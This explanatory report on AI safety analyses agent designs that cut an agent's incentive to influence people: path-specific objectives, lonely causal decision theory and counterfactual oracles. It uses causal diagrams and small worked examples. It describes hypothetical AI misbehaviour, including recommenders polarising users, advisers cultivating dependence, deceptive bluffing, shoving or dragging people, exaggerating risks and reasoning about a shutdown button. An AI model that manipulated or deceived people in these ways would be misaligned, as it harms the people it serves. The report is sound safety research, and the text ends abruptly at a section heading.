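# What AI agents lose when they are built to ignore their influence on people

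## What does it mean for an agent to ignore its influence on people?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to score well on some objective. When people are part of its surroundings, its actions change some of what they believe, want and do, and those changes can affect its score. Several researchers have proposed agents that ignore this feedback. Either the agent's objective gives it no credit for what its actions achieve through people, or the agent plans with a model of the world in which people do not react to it. Both kinds are *path-cut agents* in this report.

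Designers make an agent ignore its influence on people to prevent manipulation. But a warning, like a lie, works by changing what someone believes, so an agent with nothing to gain from lying may also have nothing to gain from warning someone. How much helpful behavior the agent loses depends on exactly what the designers remove.

### Rewards that run through a person

The usual example is a recommender system, the software that picks posts for a social media feed. Suppose its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more numerical reward, and suppose the reward is clicks. The system can then get more clicks by finding posts the user already likes, or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to get. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer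 scientist Stuart Russell as saying of such a system that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

A simulation provides some evidence that a learning algorithm will find this option. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The recommender learned to polarise its users with early recommendations, so that later recommendations catering to the polarisation would succeed more consistently. Because programmers decide how simulated users react, the experiment is informative about what the algorithm does when users can be polarised, but much less informative about how easily real people can be.

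Approval can work the same way as clicks. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser whose user repeatedly faces the same choice between two options. A user who has come to rely on the adviser gives the same answer more approval, so approval can rise without the advice improving. Cultivating reliance has a downside for the adviser, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough for the extra approval to make up for it. Without that extra approval, the adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance.

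Both cases fit the definition of reward hacking that Ward, Everitt and colleagues give in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, in which a system optimises a misspecified objective without doing the intended task. The obvious repair is an objective that penalises bad changes in the user. But then somebody has to specify which preferences a user ought to have, and few people would want to make that decision or let anyone else make it. Path-cut designs leave the question of good and bad preferences unanswered and instead try to remove the agent's reason for influencing preferences at all.

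### Reading incentives from a diagram

Most of the precise work on this question uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of what causes what in a decision problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws the agent's decisions as squares, its utility (the quantity it maximises) as diamonds, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

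Four nodes are enough for the recommender:

```
action  -->  person's state     -->  reward
action  -->  rest of the world  -->  reward
```

The action is the choice of post. The person's state includes the user's tastes and opinions, and the rest of the world includes things like how much bandwidth the video uses. Over several steps, the person and the world also affect each other, so a fuller diagram has arrows from each to the other at the next step.

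The question for safety is which of these things the agent has a reason to influence. An early definition was too broad because it counted any variable that the agent would gain from controlling. As Carey and colleagues point out, it implied that a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program had no way to do so. A variable matters for behaviour only if the agent can influence it and gains from doing so. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes this as having both the ability and a motive.

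Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this exact under the name *instrumental control incentive*. A thought experiment conveys the idea. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only by way of some variable X, and another that acts in every other way. If the choice made with the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has a control incentive on X. Formally, the incentive exists if for every optimal policy π\* there is a situation the agent can meet, and an alternative action *a*, such that

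$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a}\mid \text{observations}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{observations}\,]$$

Here U is total utility and X_a is the value X would have taken if the agent had done *a*. The left-hand side is the total utility the agent could expect if only X responded to *a* and everything else responded to the action the agent actually took.

The causal diagram alone shows whether a control incentive is possible, without computing these expectations. For a problem with a single decision, a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the rule in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has a control incentive on the grass but not on the weather, which he would like to control, because no path runs from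 his decision to the weather.

A missing path in the diagram proves that the incentive is absent, but an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another, so the presence of a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. A designer can therefore use a diagram to certify that a recommender has no incentive to change its users, but not to show that an existing recommender is changing them on purpose.

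In the four-node graph, the worrying path runs from action to person to reward. Carey and colleagues observe that little can be done about the arrow from action to person, because posts do affect readers. The objective is easier to change. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The system then gets no extra reward if the user's opinions change. This *frozen preference model* is the simplest path-cut design.

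### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The method is meant for parts of the world they call *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs. These are both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for them, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on them can easily do harm.

In their account, a state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no proper ethical ranking of the possible states, or it may be wrong to write one into a machine. A ranking may exist but be too vague for designers to state. It may also be impossible to enforce. For example, if the delicate thing is the program that computes the agent's reward, the agent could rewrite that program so that it no longer punishes tampering. The law may forbid the reward, as with deliberately moving the price of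 an asset. Or the designers may want to divide roles, as when a judge applies the law as it stands and leaves the political consequences to others.

Removing the control incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state also has what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable, manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, a software project is stable and manipulable if a program makes its user type "Delete my_repo" before erasing it, because accidental deletions become rare but anyone who wants to erase the project still can.

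They hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable too, since most people are exposed to influences that pull in many directions and still manage to think for themselves. This is a guess, and much depends on it. Stability seems hard to prove, though one counterexample is enough to show instability. A manipulable state is by definition unstable under *some* behaviour, so one would have to show that the agent's ordinary behaviour does not destabilise it.

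### The path-specific objective

The *path-specific objective*, or PSO, counts an action's effect on reward only along paths that avoid the delicate state. The agent applies it afresh at every decision:

1. Take a *default action* as the reference, together with a policy that says what the agent will do at later steps.
2. Work out how the person's state would develop if the agent took the default action.
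3. For each action the agent might really take, calculate the total reward on the assumption that the person's state develops as in step 2, whatever the action. The rest of the world responds to the action as normal.
4. Choose the action with the highest total.

In symbols, the score of an action *a* is, up to a constant that is the same for all actions,

$$U_{\pi,\;Z_{\bar a},\;a}$$

where Z is the delicate state, ā is the default action, $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course Z would take under the default, and π is the policy for later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use $Z_a$, the person's real response to the action under consideration. The change of subscript is the whole of the cut.

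The designers have to remove both the arrow from the agent's action to the person's state and the arrows to that state from the rest of the world. Otherwise the agent could still influence the person by changing something in the surroundings that the person reacts to. The arrows from the person's state to other things stay, so people still affect the world and the reward in the agent's calculation. The agent takes account of people as it finds them, but gets no credit for changing them.

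The idea of following an effect along some paths and blocking it along others comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, and medical researchers have used it to measure how a treatment works through one pathway. Beyond a single time step, experiments on the real system cannot in general measure a path-specific effect, because the person would have to respond to the default action while the world responded to a different one. Designers therefore need a simulator, or extra assumptions about how chance events in the two cases relate.

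Somebody therefore has to supply the person's assumed behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues call this the *natural distribution* and propose three ways to estimate it.

- **Policy baseline.** Imagine a trustworthy policy in charge and simulate how the person would develop under it. For a news feed, this could mean asking how a reader's views would change if the feed simply showed posts in order of date. They regard this as the most principled choice, and it demands a good simulator of the full system.
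- **State baseline.** Skip the imagined policy and write down a rule for how the person's state tends to change by itself, for instance that existing tastes strengthen slightly each week.
- **Fixed state.** Assume that the person stays as they are now. This is crude, and reasonable when little would have changed anyway. The frozen preference model is an instance of it.

In each case, the assumed state must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns. At the extreme, if the designers use the person's true response to the agent's own policy as the assumed state, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

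Indirect dependence is easy to overlook. When designers fit a user model to click records, those records come from people the recommender has already influenced. Carey and colleagues suggested learning the model from users who each saw only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another. *Discovering Agents* (2022) goes further. On one plausible reading of how a designer would obtain the user model, the recommender would behave differently if people responded differently to influence, which is a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way. Yet the diagram of the frozen-model design shows no such incentive. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, and lists the path-specific objective among the applications affected. The worry seems right as far as it goes, because a graph can show that an agent lacks an incentive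 only if its arrows are accurate for the whole arrangement, including the process that produced the agent's parts.

### Barging someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a simple example. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long route gets it there late and earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. The delicate state in this example is the person's position.

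| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person ends up in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline scores this plan differently. The person is on the path when the agent decides, so the calculation assumes they stay there whatever the agent does. Barging earns 0, and the short way also earns 0 because it still counts as blocked after the shove. The agent therefore takes the long way, which earns 1.

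A designer could also have stopped the shove with a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11 as a benchmark. They assume the agent's designers do not have this "oracle" return, because nobody could write one for a truly subtle state. They also test an agent that makes mistakes by taking a random action a tenth of the time.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward collected | Path-specific score | Reward with the penalty for barging |
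|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| PSO, no mistakes | long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSO, 10% random actions | long way, unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The PSO agent gives up nine-tenths of the available reward. This is intended because the reward function leaves out something the designers care about.

The gap between the mistake-prone agent's scores of 1.43 and 0.9, divided by the penalty of 11, implies that it barges by accident in roughly one run out of twenty. When that happens, it observes that the person is in the river and the short way is open, and it takes the short way on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues count this responsiveness as a strength, and on the penalised measure it is, because the harm has already happened and refusing to use the path would only lower the score further. But the objective holds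 the person's *current* state fixed, so at each new decision the agent takes the effects of its earlier ones as given. If the agent could also pull the person out of the water, the objective would not reward the rescue, because the rescue also changes the person's position.

### Lonely causal decision theory

The path-specific objective leaves designers to choose which parts of a person count as delicate. *Lonely causal decision theory* (LCDT) makes a more drastic cut. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) wanted to rule out deception but had no definition of it precise enough to build on, so they chose to rule out something broader that would include it.

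LCDT starts from causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the action whose causal consequences it expects to be best. An LCDT agent does the same, but first alters its causal model. It finds every path from its present decision to any other decision in the graph, whether a human's, another machine's or one of its own later ones, and deletes the last link. To predict those decisions independently of the action it takes, the agent uses a fixed prior, which is an assumption about how it will itself act, and works out what everyone else would do on average given that assumption. It therefore still expects people to act, but in the same way whatever it does.

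One test problem shows the benefit. An agent scores by matching a human's choice over a series of rounds, and it knows what the human will choose in every round but the last. In the last round the human chooses at random, unless the agent got every earlier round wrong, in which case the human copies the agent. The payoffs are set so that a causal decision theorist gets the earlier rounds wrong on purpose to guarantee a match in the last. The LCDT agent sees no connection between its early answers and the human's final choice, so it answers the earlier rounds correctly.

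LCDT deletes the agent's influence on people from its model only when the agent is making a decision. Between decisions, the agent can hold and update an accurate model in which its actions affect people, but it can't use that part of the model to choose. LCDT also needs the model to label which nodes are decisions. If the agent represents a human as a mechanism with no part marked as an agent, LCDT deletes nothing and provides no protection.

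LCDT is drastic, but it does not cover everything that the path-specific objective can. An LCDT agent ignores its influence on people's decisions. In the ice-cream problem, though, shoving the person into the river changes their position without going through any decision of theirs, so that effect stays in the agent's model. The agent also treats its own next move as having a fixed probability. If its prior gives the short way more than a one-in-ten chance, the expected value of the shove is more than 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the agent barges.

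Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) gives an earlier, related rule for an agent that maximises a quantity while ignoring whatever its action contributes through one chosen variable, such as whether someone presses its shutdown button. Some designs ignore the agent's effects on later steps rather than its effects on people. *MONA* (2025) applies the path rule to a training method that optimises each step separately, and proves that the agent has a control incentive on the current state and reward, including the overseer's approval, but none on later states and rewards. Such an agent may still have reason to please its overseer now, but not to influence the overseer for the sake of later approval.

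### Planned and incidental influence

All of these agents still affect people. A recommender with a path-specific objective still shows readers posts that influence them, but it chooses those posts for different reasons. *Planned influence* is an effect on a person that the agent chose its action to produce, while *incidental influence* is an effect that follows from an action chosen for other reasons. The cut removes planned influence along the paths it covers and leaves incidental influence in place.

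The distinction is close to the everyday one between what someone intends and what they merely cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI agents and shows that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for control incentives. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and then to its utility. An agent that optimises over a graph without such a path through people does not, in this sense, intend to change them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence serves its utility or is a side effect. An agent whose path has been cut can lack a control incentive over a user's opinions and still have an impact incentive on them.

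Incidental influence can be large and can push steadily in one direction. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. The agent shows it because it is interesting, and the user is still radicalised. In their recommendation simulation, preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random. One variable can also stand in for another. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on a permitted variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive on the forbidden one. Suppose designers treat a user's mood as delicate but let the agent try to influence how long the user's visits last. If agitated users stay longer, an agent that learns which posts lengthen visits may choose the posts that agitate.

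A path-specific objective permits any amount of change that the agent did not plan, so a designer who cares about how much people change, whatever the cause, needs a different tool. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that systems can shift preferences either intentionally or as a by-product of optimisation. It proposes limiting the difference between how a person's preferences develop under the system and how they would develop under a baseline policy. This comparison resembles a policy baseline, but its purpose is to limit total change, including side effects.

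Incidental influence need not be bad. A reader learns from a correct answer even if the agent chose it only because it was correct and gave no weight to its effect on the reader.

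## Can such an agent still plan to teach, inform, warn or ask?

An agent cannot plan to teach, inform, warn or ask if the cut covers the belief or choice it would have to change. A warning can be correct and still achieve nothing if it changes nobody's behaviour. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy, who wrote that weather forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing their users' decisions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's *quality*, which is how well it matches what then happens, from its *value*, which is the benefit people get from using it. A path-cut agent can have a reason to make high-quality forecasts but no reason to care about their value, because that value comes entirely from the forecasts' effect on people's decisions.

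### Splitting an action's value in two

To work out what the cut removes, we have to separate an action's effects by causal path. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) shows how to do this with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Pearl defines the drug's *natural direct effect* as the improvement it would bring if every patient took the same amount of aspirin as they would have without the drug. The path-specific objective has the same form, with the person's state in place of the aspirin and the default action in place of no drug.

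Write ā for the default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ for the person's behaviour under it. The expected gain from taking action *a* instead of the default is then the sum of two parts:

$$U_a - U_{\bar a} \;=\; \underbrace{(U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - U_{\bar a})}_{D(a)} \;+\; \underbrace{(U_a - U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}})}_{M(a)}$$

The direct part, D, is what the action would gain if the person behaved as they do under the default. The mediated part, M, is what the person's real response adds. A path-specific agent ranks actions by D alone.

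M includes more than persuasion. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a drug that works on him only with aspirin. The treatment cures him, yet its natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, neither path has any effect alone. In the split above, the whole cure goes into M. Pearl shows that separately measured direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but not necessarily in other models. A path-cut agent therefore gives no credit to anything that helps only when people respond to it. For example, it assigns no value to unlocking a shelter unless it assumes that people would have gone there anyway.

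How much this matters depends on what else the agent could do. The agent loses nothing from the cut if the action with the highest D also has the highest total. That happens when people respond in the same way to every available action, or when their response favours the action that already has the highest D.

If D is the same for every action, all of the value comes through influence on people, so the agent is indifferent between its actions. It might still do the helpful thing by chance. But speaking usually takes some time or effort, and if the agent gives that even slight weight, it will stay silent.

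Otherwise the agent may choose a worse action. Let a\* be the truly best action and â the one the agent picks. Then

$$\text{loss} = [M(a^*) - M(\hat a)] - [D(\hat a) - D(a^*)]$$

The second bracket is never negative, because the agent picked â for having the highest D. So the loss is at most the first bracket, which is how much more people's responses add to the best action than to â. This loss is small when people barely respond to the agent, but nothing in the design limits it when they respond strongly.

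Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate how large the mediated part of an effect can be. They simulate a clinician and an AI system who together treat a patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In one run the treatment fails. They estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition. These shares come from a single simulated scenario, and they don't exactly match what a cut would remove, because the method measures the patient's share by starting from the new action and working back to the old one.

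### A flood warning

An invented example shows how the agent goes wrong. A river will flood a house with probability 0.2, and if the person is still inside, the loss is 100. The person leaves beforehand with probability 0.1 if not warned and 0.9 if warned. The agent can say nothing, which adds no loss, warn the person, which adds a loss of 1, or build a barrier, which prevents the flood loss but adds a loss of 10.

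The true expected costs are:

- silence: 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18
- warning: 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 3
- barrier: 10

The agent should warn the person. A path-cut agent makes the same calculation, except that it assumes the person's chance of leaving stays at what it would be under the default action, whatever the agent does.

| Action | True cost | Cost to the agent if the default is silence | Cost to the agent if the default is warning |
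|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 18 | 18 | **2** |
| Warn | **3** | 19 | 3 |
| Build the barrier | 10 | **10** | 10 |

With silence as the default, the agent builds the barrier. The warning's real advantage over silence is 15, which is 16 from the person's response minus 1 subtracted for giving it. The cut removes the 16 and leaves the 1, so the agent calculates that a warning is 1 worse than silence. The barrier keeps the person safe, but the outcome is 7 worse than it needed to be. The agent chose the barrier because it was the only option that worked without the person's cooperation.

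An agent like this chooses plans that don't rely on influencing people. If the barrier cost only 2.5, it would be the best option, and the agent would lose nothing by ignoring its influence on the person. If the barrier cost 30, the agent would do nothing, since 18 is less than 30, and would leave the person in the flood even though a one-sentence warning would probably have got them out.

Trying to fix this by making warning the default, so that the agent starts by assuming the person is well informed, makes things worse. The agent now assumes that the person will leave with probability 0.9 even without a warning, so it stays silent to avoid the loss that comes with warning. The true loss is 18, the worst of the three. An agent that picked one of the three actions at random would have an average loss of about 10.3.

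No default assumption about whether the person will leave makes the agent choose to warn them. If the agent assumes that the person will leave with probability *q* whether or not it warns them, silence has an expected loss of 20(1 − *q*) and a warning has an expected loss of 20(1 − *q*) + 1. Warning is therefore always worse by 1. The agent builds the barrier when *q* is below 0.5 and says nothing when *q* is above 0.5.

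This is a problem for the policy baseline, which takes the person's assumed behaviour from a trustworthy policy. For a flood, that policy would presumably include warning people, so the agent would rely on a warning that nobody has given. Holding the person's state fixed is cruder, but it sets *q* to 0, so the agent at least builds the barrier. LCDT has a stranger version of the same problem. An LCDT agent doesn't warn the person if its prior over its own actions makes it more likely than not that it will warn them.

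Designers could instead require the assumed behaviour to match how people really respond to the agent's choice. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* takes this approach. In the flood example, only the barrier meets this requirement. If the agent warns the person, they will probably leave, and silence then looks better than warning. If the agent says nothing, the person will probably stay, and the barrier then looks better than silence.

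In other problems, no single action is a solution, because whichever one the agent takes, another would have scored better. Taylor describes an AI with a shutdown button, whose designers score it on paperclips made if nobody presses the button and on shutting down promptly if somebody does. If it makes ten paperclips, a person presses the button, and shutting down at once would have scored better. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would have scored better. The AI's other two options, pressing the button and destroying it, fail in the same way. The only solution is to choose at random between shutting down at once and making ten paperclips, with equal probability.

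An agent can also work around people in ways much less pleasant than building a barrier. Suppose it can carry the person out of the house by force, at a penalty of 4. A path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate gives the agent no credit for this, but LCDT does, as it does for the shove into the river. If the person's chance of leaving is assumed to be 0.1, the LCDT agent compares total penalties of 18, 19, 10 and 4, picks the lowest, and drags the person out without telling them about the flood.

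### Asking someone to step aside

In the ice-cream example from the previous section, the agent has no polite option. It can take the long way for a reward of 1, or shove the person off the short way for a reward of 10. We can add a fourth action, *ask*, which carries no penalty and leads the person to step aside, opening the short way at the next step.

| Agent | Plan | Reward | Reward with the penalty of 11 for barging |
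|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ask or barge, then short way | 10 | 10 or −1 |
| Standard, with the penalty in its reward | ask, then short way | 10 | 10 |
| PSO, person's position held fixed | long way | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent is indifferent between asking and shoving, which is a good reason not to build one. The path-specific agent is also indifferent between them. It gives both a value of zero because its calculation treats the short way as still blocked after either, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

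Farquhar and colleagues could say that their agent did as well as possible on the penalised measure, because in their version every route to the larger reward went through the river. Once the agent can ask, the best possible score is 10, but the agent still gets 1. Their example fairly demonstrates that the cut prevents barging, but it can't show what the agent loses because of it, since the example gives the agent no acceptable way to influence the person.

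Changing the default fails here too. Suppose the default is a courteous policy that would ask the person to move. The agent then assumes that the person will be out of the way at the next step, whatever it does now, so asking, barging and walking up to the blocked path all score 10. If asking and barging each take a little effort, the agent walks up to the path and finds it blocked. It then makes the same calculation again, and keeps waiting for the person to move without asking.

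### Approval from a program and approval from a person

Shimi and Hubinger, who invented LCDT, acknowledged this drawback. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, they work through small decision problems on paper, some to test for deception and others to test for competence. In the simplest competence test, a human chooses one action with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, and the agent scores a point for making the same choice. The agent's choice doesn't influence the human's, so LCDT has no causal link to cut, and the agent correctly picks the likelier action.

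In the next test, the agent chooses between two actions and gets 1 for the one its designers want and 0 for the other. In the first version, the score comes directly from comparing the agent's action with the wanted one, and an LCDT agent solves it. In the second, a human looks at the action and gives the score. The payoffs are the same, but an LCDT agent cuts the link from its action to the human, so it expects the same score for either action and is indifferent, even if it knows which one is right. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a loss of capability and add that such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it".

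The same reasoning applies to asking for information. Suppose an agent does not know which of two files its user wants to keep. The user's reply is a decision, so an LCDT agent expects the same replies whether or not it asks, and therefore has no reason to ask. It has no reason to teach either, because the benefit of a lesson comes from what the student later decides to do.

In a comment on the post, Koen Holtman extends the approval result to ordinary reinforcement learning in which a person supplies the reward. An LCDT agent planning for this reward expects the same amount from every policy, so it rates a random policy as highly as any other. Holtman concludes that the agent would stop responding to its reward signal and be uncompetitive as an economic tool. If a sensor or software supplies the reward, and the agent's model does not label that source as an agent, Holtman expects that LCDT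 may perform very well. The agent can then pursue its task with less reason to control or deceive bystanders.

Human approval is a common source of reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people judge a model's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as rewarding outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. LCDT is a decision rule, not a training method, so a model could still be trained on such ratings and use LCDT for something else. But an LCDT agent that tried to choose outputs that would earn good ratings would have no basis for choosing, because it ignores its influence on the people who give them.

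An LCDT agent could be harmful as well as unhelpful. Joe Collman argues in the same discussion that it would accept arbitrarily bad effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere, if those effects came about through other agents' decisions. The bound on the loss given above allows for this, because it puts no limit on M. Hubinger replies that LCDT was never supposed to produce a well-behaved agent by itself, only one that doesn't hide bad behaviour during training, so that developers can see and correct it. That is a reasonable defence of LCDT as a safety measure, but developers would still have to find a way to make the agent useful to people whose responses it ignores.

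An agent loses less when its designers mark fewer parts of a person's state as delicate. In their recommendation simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they thought it fine to win loyalty by serving people well. Likewise, if designers mark only a person's political opinions as delicate, the agent will warn about a flood as readily as any other agent. But it will also have a reason to say that the chance of flooding is 90% when it is 20%, if that gets more people out of their houses.

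### Two signalling games

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents with a path-specific objective on two small games and got contrasting results. In each game, a signaller knows something, and a target sees what the signaller does and then acts.

In the first, a war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

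Without a safeguard, the signaller learns always to defend. The target's best reply is to attack only those who retreat, so a weak signaller avoids attack by bluffing. The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision. The signaller then optimises only for the point it gets for the suitable move, so it retreats when weak and the target attacks it. This is the best honest policy, and under the payoffs above it lowers the signaller's average payoff only slightly, from 2.9 with bluffing to 2.8.

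The second game is about giving information. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the target bets on its value. The signaller sees X and reports a number. It gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). An unrestrained signaller reports the truth nine times in ten and misleads the target the other time. The target still does best to believe the reports.

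Here the path-specific agent learns nothing. All the signaller's utility comes through the target's bet, so without that arrow every report is equally good for the signaller. The signaller's reports carry no information about X, and the target has to guess.

Sahbane and colleagues report which policies were deceptive and which were optimal. The rules also determine how often each policy leads the target to the right decision.

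| Game | Unrestrained signaller | PSO signaller | Best honest signaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting game | 90% | 33% | 100% |

The cut helps the person it is supposed to protect in the war game, but not in the betting game. There, the target would be far better off with a policy that is honest nine times in ten than with one that has no reason to be either honest or dishonest.

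Both games are tiny and have a single round. Sahbane and colleagues fixed the target's policy in advance, and they acknowledge that anyone can find the best policies by hand. The games are weak evidence of how real systems would behave, but the failure in the second game will recur in games of any size wherever influence is the agent's only source of utility, however capable the agent is. Sahbane and colleagues note that the objective that stops an agent deceiving a person also stops it persuading, teaching or coordinating with them. The other method they tested, which rejects deceptive policies during training and leaves the arrow in place, found the best honest policy in both games.

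### Informing without planning to

The war game also shows how a path-cut agent can still be informative. The weak signaller retreats because retreating suits it, and the target learns the truth from watching, even though nobody rewarded the signaller for revealing it. But such an agent has no incentive to be clear. If its designers score it on whether each step of a proof is valid, it has no reason to prefer a proof that a student can follow.

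Collman says that an LCDT agent would not spend effort hiding what it had done, but would not clearly choose to reveal it either, since it has no incentive to do so. Ruling out a cover-up is valuable. But if the agent notices that a bridge is unsafe while doing something else, people will find out only if they happen to look at its records.

A more dependable approach is to score the agent's answers against a standard that does not depend on how people react to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, design a question-answering system, or *oracle*, on this principle. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer for accuracy. Whenever people do get to read the answer, the oracle gets no reward at all. In symbols, its reward is

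$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for reporting the true expected value. The oracle does best to report $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects if nobody ever reads the answer. It can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because it earns something only when there are none.

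Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a forecast is published, the company makes 70% of what it would have made plus 60% of the predicted profit. So a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. As intended, training reduced the network's error to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for published ones. A network rewarded instead for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5.

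For warnings, this gap between the oracle's prediction and what then happens is useful. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want the answers to be self-negating prophecies. In the flood example, suppose someone asks how likely the flood is to catch the person at home. The oracle answers 18%, which is correct for a world in which nobody reads the answer. If the person takes this as a warning, the true probability falls to 2%. An oracle scored on what happened after publication would lose points because its warning had worked. The counterfactual oracle loses no points, so it can warn people effectively even though it has no incentive to do so.

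The oracle informs people only when somebody asks. Designers also have to specify the question precisely enough for an automatic process to score the answer. To learn whether a medical treatment will work, they have to make sure someone really tries the treatment when an erasure hides the answer. Each erasure also withholds an answer that somebody may have needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this last problem. Its erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people in the real world always see the answer.

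Bengio and colleagues propose a broader version of the idea, called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor's training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the training signal depends only on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, and never on what happens after somebody uses a prediction. They prove, under stated assumptions, that training under this design is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, they give only requirements for the step that prepares the data, not a finished algorithm.

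Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. Asked how likely the flood is to catch the person at home, an accurate predictor would answer 2% if they get a warning and 18% if they don't. That difference gives anyone who wants the person to survive a reason to warn them. The predictor does not act on that reason, because nothing in its training rewards one outcome over another. Bengio and colleagues leave all such choices to separate code around the predictor, which people can inspect. They use this code mainly to withhold answers that the predictor forecasts will cause harm. If designers also let the code send a warning whenever the risk is much higher without one, the system as a whole is again planning its influence on people.

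## How much do assistants and tutors gain from planning for the effect of their words?

A path-cut agent gives up whatever its words would have achieved through people. How much a real assistant would lose this way is an empirical question, and the closest measurements come from researchers who train language models in two ways, scoring each reply either by itself or by what happens after a user or student reads it and responds. The difference in results gives a rough estimate of how much a model gains from planning its influence.

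The comparison is rough because scoring replies one at a time does not remove all credit for their effect on the user. A judge who reads a single reply may still give a clarifying question a good mark, because judges know what such questions are for, and this makes the loss look smaller than it is. The comparison can also make the loss look too large. A model that looks ahead gets credit for setting up its own later replies as well as for changing what the user does, and a path-specific objective need only remove the second kind of credit.

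### Learning which question to ask

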